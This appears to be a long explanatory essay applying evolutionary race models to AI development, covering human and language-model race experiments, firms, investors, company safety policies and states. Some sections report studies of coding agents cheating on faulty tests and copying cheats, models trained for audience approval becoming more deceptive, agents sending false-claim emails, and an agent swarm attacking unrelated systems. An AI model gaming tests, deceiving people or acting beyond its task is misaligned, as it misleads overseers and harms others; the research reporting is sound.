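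In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants, who each played a company. The round payoffs and the speed advantage of 1.5 came from the original race game. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The player with the most progress won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

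Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. As in the original game, the risk grew with the player's share of UNSAFE moves. The maximum risk here was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Between rounds, participants saw both players' moves, earnings and progress.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onwards. The table shows their choices alongside the average payoff to a player who always chose UNSAFE. Whatever the maximum risk, a player who always chose SAFE would average 59 points against a rival who did the same and 5.4 against one who always chose UNSAFE.

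| Maximum setback risk | Always unsafe, safe rival | Always unsafe, unsafe rival | UNSAFE choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the payoff to constant UNSAFE play by three-quarters, yet people chose UNSAFE just as often. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, before collecting data, the prediction that people would choose it less often at the higher risk. They also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect play, but the data did not support this either.

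The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. People in it chose UNSAFE significantly more often, but 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences between the three groups are no longer significant.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance. When participants had just chosen SAFE, their odds of switching to UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen UNSAFE. People who started with UNSAFE also tended to choose it more often later, although this link weakens when the regression includes the rival's moves and the state of the race.

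The evidence that players choose UNSAFE more often when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen SAFE, each step of lead lowered the odds of UNSAFE by about a quarter, though this result is barely statistically significant. When a player had just chosen UNSAFE, the regression coefficients suggest that being ahead went with a slightly higher chance of choosing it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players who often choose UNSAFE will usually be ahead as a result.

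Both results are weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own overall tendency towards UNSAFE. The rival's last move then raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and neither this effect nor that of race position quite reaches significance. Individual choices are also hard to predict. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that a program trained to predict them from the players' last moves, the gap, the risk and the round had a balanced accuracy of 54 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

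All the risk in this experiment was private, so nobody's carelessness could harm a rival or an outsider. Each race had only two players. Because everyone had a competitor, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. People working alone might also have chosen UNSAFE for its higher payoff in each round.

### How well the evolutionary model predicts these choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of their game. It contains the three strategies from the original race game and a fourth that plays UNSAFE first and then copies its rival. As in the earlier race models, 100 players copy each other's strategies under the Fermi rule and occasionally switch at random.

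With strong selection (β = 2) and a mutation rate of 0.02, the model predicts 99.2 per cent UNSAFE play at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98.0 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 1.9 per cent at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. People's UNSAFE play showed no comparable drop. Fernández Domingos and Han fixed the mutation rate at 0.05 and found that β = 0.01 best fit people's choices.

Payoffs in this model are totals for a whole race, so gaps of 50 points are common. At β = 2, a learner is almost certain to copy a role model that earned 10 points more. At β = 0.01, the probability of copying is 0.525 for the same 10-point gap and only 0.62 for a 50-point gap. One update in 20 ignores payoffs.

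If payoffs had no influence and all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be UNSAFE. In each of the three groups, people's share of UNSAFE moves was closer to half than to the strong-selection prediction. A model that fits the data only with this much noise is of little use for predicting how a particular race will go.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group because their revised model predicted a clearer difference there, and the difference did appear in the predicted direction. But they had chosen the four strategies after seeing how the first participants played, and the different mix of nationalities could also explain the result.

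The model's prediction of safety at high risk also depends on an unusual rule that the loser of a race never faces a setback. Against a constantly unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player also switches to UNSAFE but stays half a step behind, so it loses the race and avoids any setback. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it averages 16.6 points, while two constantly unsafe players average 6.8 each. Trailing would not protect a company if it could still cause an accident that ruined it.

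### Do people copy success?

The race experiment is a poor test of imitation because each person ran only one race. A participant who played UNSAFE after a rival did might have been copying a more profitable choice, retaliating or trying not to fall behind. UNSAFE always earned more in the round, so all three motives lead to the same move.

Other experiments separate them better. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a small grid for 50 rounds. Some saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, while others saw only the moves. In both groups, cooperation fell from about 50 to 30 per cent in about the first ten rounds. But seeing earnings lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28 per cent, and people who saw them were more likely to switch to a neighbour's strategy when that neighbour was further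 ahead in earnings. Payoffs therefore influenced whom people copied, as the Fermi rule assumes.

People also change strategy when they have no one to copy. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 players in a similar game. Players were again more likely to switch when the payoff gap was larger, but they often switched even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as them. This experimenting became less frequent over 25 rounds but never stopped.

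It also broke up the clusters that protect cooperators in many models. Cooperation was no more common among players with fixed neighbours than among players whose neighbours changed every round. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the copying rules they had fitted to these players, a fixed grid still gave cooperators no advantage, even in much larger populations. These results support imitation of success as one part of human behaviour, but give little support to models in which mutation is so rare that everyone usually plays the same strategy.

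### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* put language models into the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had designed. Each model played against copies of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose UNSAFE, alongside the human results.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
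| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose UNSAFE 22 per cent of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time. Opus chose UNSAFE almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This pattern also earns more points when both players always act alike. Constant UNSAFE play earns each player 61 points at 10 per cent risk and 7 at 90 per cent, compared with 59 for constant SAFE play.

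The models also differed in what best predicted their next choice. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the rival's last move; for GPT-5 nano, the gap between the players; and for two of the Gemini models, the level of risk. GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human average, but its choices had no strong predictor. Even models with similar totals may therefore respond very differently to a new rival or a new rule.

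Instructions had a much larger effect than any of these. Models told to act as the most risk-seeking executive played UNSAFE 50 to 98 percentage points more often than models told to act as the most cautious one. A company that delegated decisions to such a model could change its behaviour with a one-sentence instruction, without waiting for selection to favour a different strategy.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano chose UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. In the evolutionary model, careful developers have worse prospects as a race gets more crowded, but neither language model chose UNSAFE steadily more often as the number of players grew. These results come from only two small models, with ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

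It is unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers tested this in detail for only one, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly in only 37 per cent of tests, updated it correctly after a move in 22 per cent, and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17 per cent. Its rate of UNSAFE play varied between 0 and about 33 per cent when the story around the game changed but the rules did not, so the payoff table is a weak guide to how a model like this behaves.

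### Training models to win an audience

Selection on payoffs needs a process that keeps what succeeds and discards what fails. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) created such a process by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The model being trained wrote two versions of each text, and another language model, simulating 20 readers, chose between them. Training reinforced the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

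In the paper's headline results, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods, and the increases in harm are relative to low starting levels. The table covers only the second training method and shows the share of texts that GPT-4o judged to contain a false or misleading claim.

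| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Deceptive texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate and attracted more readers. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but gained almost no extra customers. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the change may come from the training itself rather than from selecting winning texts.

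The gain in persuasion held with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. The harms depended more on the audience. With a second set of simulated readers, defined by age, income and similar traits, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

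This is the most direct evidence here that rewarding success can spread harmful behaviour when that behaviour helps agents win. Whether it helps depends on the market. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), a simulated market with ten models, telling agents that their economic survival was at stake raised the rate of harmful choices by an average of 14.8 percentage points. But ethical agents earned more, so harmful behaviour was a poor strategy and selection on payoffs would have worked against it.

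### Cheating by example

Behaviour can also spread between AI agents without retraining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault or cheat.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was told to cheat every round. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

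In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, so cheating neighbours were not the only influence. Vaid isolated the causes better in smaller experiments by showing agents the same cheat and changing only its label. When the cheat was labelled as accepted by the system, 96 per cent of agents copied it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision, 68 per cent still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who saw them cheated anyway.

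The effect of the label is consistent with agents imitating success. But if they copied only successful methods, a rejected cheat would not have spread, so they must also have been copying a method they could see. Some agents cheated without an example. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty team record without that sentence.

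Whether the change lasts depends on the setting. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. In a different experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

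Agents also respond in kind to deception. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between competing business agents were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. Agents were more likely to send such an email after receiving one, much as people in the race experiment were more likely to choose UNSAFE after their rival did. But these emails became less common over time, so responding in kind did not lead to steady escalation.

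In Vaid's networks, agents gained no extra work by cheating and were not removed from the population for being honest. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) come closer to selection on payoffs in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They found that cheating can spread from one coding agent to another, and that a system which divides work among agents can come to favour those that cheat. An agent that gains work by passing faulty checks has the kind of growth advantage that the replicator equation describes.

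## What firms must be like for the models to apply

When a coding agent cheats and the system gives it more tasks as a result, its method spreads directly. Companies do not reproduce, and one that falls behind can change its methods instead of disappearing. The replicator equation can still describe them, because growth, imitation and learning from experience can each produce it. But these processes require different things of a company and run at very different speeds.

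### Three routes to the replicator equation

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made growth the basis of an economic theory in 1982. They compared a company's routines, its settled ways of doing things, to genes. A company that expands teaches its routines to new staff and applies them to new products, so the routines spread with the company. Suppose company i earns a profit of π_i per dollar of capital and every company reinvests a fraction a of its profit. If π̄ is the industry's average profit per dollar, the company's share of the industry's capital follows:

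ds_i/dt = a s_i (π_i − π̄)

If one company earns 20 per cent on its capital, its rival earns 10 per cent and both reinvest half, the more profitable company's capital grows 5 percentage points faster each year. If they started at equal size, it would hold 62 per cent of their combined capital after ten years. Nelson and Winter also let companies with poor profits search for better routines, so growth was not the only source of change in their models.

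Imitation needs no growth at all. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that players produce the replicator equation if they compare themselves with someone chosen at random, switch only if that person did better, and do so with a probability proportional to the gap. Writing k for the factor of proportion and x for the share of cooperators:

dx/dt = k x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Players see single results, which include luck. But because the probability of switching is proportional to the gap between the two results, good and bad luck cancel out on average. The probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how fast players can switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the largest possible gap is 5, so k, the constant of proportionality, is at most 1/5. At that maximum, the share of cooperators takes about 33 comparisons per player to fall from 99 to 1 per cent, or about eight years for companies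 that review their rivals' methods once a quarter.

A single company can also follow the equation by learning from its own results, as Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997. Suppose it chooses action i with probability p_i and receives a payoff u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of that action by u(1 − p_i) and lowers the probability p_j of every other action by up_j. Averaged over the actions it might have chosen:

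expected change in p_i = p_i (u_i − ū)

Here u_i is the average payoff to action i and ū is the company's average payoff over all its actions. Suppose a company is careful with half its releases, and a careful release earns 0.4 and a careless one 0.6. After a careful release, the probability that the next one is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.7. After a careless release, it falls to 0.2. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability falls on average to 0.45, a drop of 0.05, which matches the formula. The "share" of careful strategies is now how often one company is careful, rather than the proportion of careful companies in the industry. Over a long period, the company can get stuck on the worse action by chance, which the replicator equation does not capture.

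| Process | What spreads | What counts as payoff | What sets the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | A company's own routines | Profit, or whatever else pays for expansion | The gap between growth rates |
| Imitation | A practice that rivals can see | Visible success, such as revenue or rankings | How often managers compare and act |
| Learning from results | The company's own past choices | What its own releases earned or cost | The number of comparable releases |

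AI companies may sometimes imitate one another. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but the practice had not yet proved commercially successful, since two months is too short to tell. Between the two announcements, both companies had also signed an accord that called for outside auditors.

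There is better evidence that developers respond to each other's capabilities. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used data from LM Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. It found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind competitors, yet kept their own strengths. This is looser than the faithful copying that the replicator equation assumes. It is also consistent with companies investing wherever they expect the largest gain, which is how the paper models them.

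OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 looks more like learning from results. A swarm of its agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools.

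This kind of learning works poorly when harm is rare. If one careless release in 100 causes an accident, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten in a row will go well, and each success strengthens the habit. Amodei urges every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A company that did so would be learning from a rival's failure. Neither Schlag's rule nor Börgers and Sarin's includes learning from others' failures.

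### How strongly markets select

The growth route requires customers and capital to move towards better companies. In manufacturing, where economists have studied this movement most, it is weak. Chad Syverson found that within a narrowly defined American industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Strong selection would have removed most of that gap.

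Alex Coad tested the principle of "growth of the fitter" on French manufacturers in 2007. More profitable companies grew faster afterwards, but the effect was so small that Coad suggested treating profit and growth as practically independent. In 2015, Giovanni Dosi and co-authors compared manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Differences in productivity explained at most about a fifth of the variation in growth, and changes in a company's productivity explained more than its level did.

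With productivity explaining a fifth of the variation in growth, the company with the better productivity record in a randomly chosen pair would grow faster about 65 per cent of the time, if growth and productivity followed a normal distribution. In the finite-population models, this corresponds to low selection intensity, and having few firms adds further randomness.

Dosi and co-authors also found that most of an industry's productivity growth came from improvements within companies, not from more productive companies taking market share from less productive ones. An industry can therefore become more or less careful with little change in market shares.

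Competition in AI may work faster, because many customers can switch models without replacing any equipment. But quick switching may not produce a single winner. Raman and colleagues found that usage spread across more developers as more models reached similar performance at the top. This finding is hard to reconcile with the short version of the AI race game, in which the first to finish takes the whole prize.

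### Anthropic and OpenAI

Revenue makes it possible to measure the growth route for two real competitors. If companies A and B have revenues R_A and R_B, which grow at rates g_A and g_B, then:

d ln(R_A/R_B)/dt = g_A − g_B

Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times its level a year before. The natural logarithm of revenue rose by 2.5 for Anthropic and 1.1 for OpenAI, a difference in growth rates of about 1.4 a year. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about 30 to 63 per cent.

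Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners as revenue, and OpenAI does not. According to Axios, counting OpenAI's sales in the same way raised an estimate of its annualised revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion. If the same proportional adjustment applied to the quarterly figures in both years, Anthropic's share would have risen from 23 to 55 per cent. The growth gap would still be 1.4, because multiplying a company's revenue by a constant does not change its growth rate.

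This is extremely fast compared with other industries. Even if the gap stayed at 1.4 a year, a company would still need 6.6 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the pair's combined revenue.

These figures don't show how much safety contributes to a company's growth. The formula holds for any two companies, whatever made one grow faster. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their products, customers, prices and access to computing power, and a single gap in growth cannot show how much each difference contributed. In February 2026, in the middle of the year measured here, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development, so the figures are consistent both with caution attracting customers and with relaxing it helping the company grow. If safety accounted for a tenth of the gap, it would move an evenly divided market only to 53.5 and 46.5 per cent in a year.

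*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Suppose a developer without such monitoring could use the computing power it saved to move 1.2 times as fast. In a short race between two developers, the dilemma zone would then run from a setback probability of 0.17 to 0.72. No comparable figure exists for the setback probability itself, so we cannot tell which zone the companies are in.

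### Few companies of very different sizes

A decision inside one large company can matter about as much as a year of selection between companies. Suppose companies A and B make up the whole market, and score 0.8 and 0.6 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. If A's market share rises from 30 to 63 per cent, the revenue-weighted average score rises by 0.07. If A then relaxes its precautions and its score falls by 0.1, the average falls by 0.06, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

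The replicator equation leaves out such jumps. It also treats companies that use the same strategy as interchangeable, although a careful company with most of the market has different options from a careful newcomer. Han and colleagues similarly say that models of people and AI systems cannot easily represent actors that differ widely, or agents that act together because one company owns them.

### Investors as selectors

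AI companies also grow by spending money they have not yet earned. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The $30 billion is three times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

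Investors therefore help decide which company's routines spread. They respond to expected profits, whereas in the models routines spread according to past profits. This can favour careful developers if investors expect accidents to drive customers away, or careless ones if they expect the first company to reach some capability to dominate the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the communication scholar Dave Karpf describes companies racing both for market share and for "investor cash", and expects the worst possible outcomes if nothing restrains them.

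Investors also have reason to ignore part of the harm. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so if a company worth $1.4 trillion caused a disaster that cost the world $10 trillion, its owners would bear at most 14 per cent of the loss. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu notes, and still expected to raise money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may expect those decisions to be harder once OpenAI answers to public shareholders, though its private investors also want a return.

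### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers in the AI race game keep one strategy for a whole race. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

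Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer contribute to safety research.

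The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its commitments to delay development apply in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
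- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments do not cover.

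OpenAI sets a different kind of condition in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when it appeared in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was rewriting the framework by August, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* applied it to Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's critical level of cybersecurity capability.

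The table compares both policies with the race game's "conditionally safe" strategy.

| Rule | When it requires extra caution | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally safe | In the first round, and after the rival plays SAFE | It plays UNSAFE |
| OpenAI's clause | By default | It may relax its requirements partway |
| Anthropic's commitments to delay | When it has a clear lead, or strong evidence that all close competitors are careful | It keeps to its own plan and may still pause |

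OpenAI's rule is closer to the model's conditionally safe strategy, because it starts from caution and reacts to what a rival has done. But a conditionally safe player becomes as careless as its rival, whereas OpenAI promises to stay more careful. The rival would therefore keep some of its speed advantage, and in a short race even a small lead is enough to win the whole prize.

A conditionally safe player trusts its rival until the rival plays UNSAFE, but Anthropic's second commitment reverses the burden of proof and applies only when there is strong evidence that the rival is safe. Suppose two equally capable companies both followed this rule. Both would be bound if each could show the other strong safeguards, but if neither could, neither would be bound, even though both were following their policies correctly. This resembles a Stag Hunt, in which the same rule supports two very different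 outcomes. The evidence must also cover every close competitor. If there were five, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of providing convincing evidence, the condition would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

None of the race game's strategies matches the commitment that applies when Anthropic leads. That commitment is closer to what the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is to stop at a chosen distance past the safety threshold and wait until either the threshold or its rival catches up.

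### Foresight and the calls to slow down

Anthropic weakened its pledge because it feared a situation in which careful developers pause and others press ahead, which it acknowledges in the policy "has not yet arisen". A company that learned only from past payoffs could not have responded to that prospect. Foresight can therefore speed up a race as well as slow it down, since a company that expects its rivals to be careless may relax its own precautions before any of them does.

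Many people inside the companies wanted to use foresight differently. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh count more than 1,300 signatories by late September and describe the statement as a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

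In an essay that followed in September, Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about such risks.

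The plan has three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators to check whether companies kept their promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps need partners. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support.

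None of the three derivations of the replicator equation produces a competitor that asks everyone to slow down. In a model of imitation, a company adopts restraint only after restraint has worked well for another company, but the chief executives who supported a joint slowdown were responding to a disaster that had not happened. Their support is what one would expect from companies that want to slow down but not alone. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a commercial disadvantage to do so. Amodei presents slowing down together as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic commits in its own policy to a delay regardless of its rivals' safeguards only while it has a clear lead.

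Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The worry is serious because limiting everyone's progress also makes it harder for a challenger to overtake the leader. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In the laboratory markets described earlier, players who learned to hold back together also raised their profits at the expense of buyers, and a competition authority could find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. The danger is no less real because the leader would benefit from a slowdown, but that benefit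 is a reason to let someone else set the pace.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

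1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

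The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

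In the model of voluntary commitments, anyone who breaks a pledge faces a sanction, and pledgers stop taking safety precautions when a rival refuses to pledge. The accord provides for neither. It also does not limit the speed of development, so a company could comply fully and still race.

Its audits could still provide the strong evidence about competitors' safeguards that Anthropic's second commitment depends on and that the conditional policies lack, if the results reached other companies. Much depends on the standard the auditors apply, since controls can work as intended and still be weak. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies would form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. All six signatories are American, so the audits would not give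 them such evidence about competitors in China.

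## What states must be like for the models to apply

Any limits that also covered developers in China would need an agreement between governments. Some political scientists think competition shapes states much as it shapes companies, by spreading successful policies and removing bad ones. But there are only about 200 states, and two of them lead in AI. States also differ enormously in size, rarely cease to exist and can plan ahead.

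### Selection among states

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for selection in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them, so Waltz argued that they must look after their own security or risk decline and destruction. Competition removes those that fail to do so, and the rest copy whoever is doing well, so states become more alike over time. The political scientist John Mearsheimer points out in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that this theory doesn't assume that states are rational. Waltz expected many of them to act unwisely and suffer for it.

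*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces the argument to economists such as Armen Alchian. Faced with evidence that managers don't calculate how to maximise profit, they replied that companies which happen to act profitably are the ones that survive.

Elimination is far weaker among states. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, one state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so the average risk of death was about 0.5 per cent a year. If a foolish policy tripled this risk to 1.5 per cent and nothing else affected its spread, the share of states with that policy would take about 920 years to fall from 99 to 1 per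 cent.

Location also mattered more than policy in some cases. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, while power was only weakly linked to survival. Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, whereas a strategy that disappears under the replicator equation never returns.

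Fazal credits the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted after the Second World War. Altman (2020) disagrees, concluding in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the reverse. Attempts to seize parts of states remained common, but challengers increasingly chose small, undefended areas where they were less likely to provoke a war. Fazal (2025) warns in *Conquests Are Back* that the norm is now crumbling. But even if states died as often as they did in the nineteenth century, that would be too slow to select between AI policies.

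Rendall tries to save Waltz's argument by proposing that states are selected for great-power status rather than survival. Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive with very different policies, but few states become great powers and remain so. Those that do tend to have institutions and beliefs that favour expansion, even when expansion makes them less safe. A policy can also spread when other states copy it. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, and Germany copied it and later eclipsed France. Rendall adds that democracy favours caution, because voters reward politicians who keep them safe.

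This version fits AI better than one based on survival, because both leading states could race harder than their security requires without risking elimination. But states don't copy every source of power. For example, only nine have nuclear weapons, eighty years after the first atomic bomb.

### Two rivals that each adjust

Two states are too few for a strategy to spread through a population. Each can still adjust its own mix of policies by learning from results, which can also lead a single company to follow the replicator equation. Let x be the share of decisions in which state A shows restraint, for example by finishing safety tests before deploying a military system, and let y be the same share for state B. Restraint and escalation compete within each state, so this is a replicator equation with two populations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

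dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 + x)

Both rates are negative for every mix, so mutual restraint disappears. In the Stag Hunt with a stag worth 10 and a hare worth 3, hunting stag represents restraint:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 3)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 3)

Each state becomes more restrained when the other shows restraint more than 60 per cent of the time. If both start above that level, mutual restraint becomes permanent, and if both start below it, restraint disappears. If only one starts below it, mutual restraint can still become permanent, provided the other starts high enough. If state B starts at 40 per cent, state A must start above 78 per cent, and if B starts at 20 per cent, A must start above 92 per cent.

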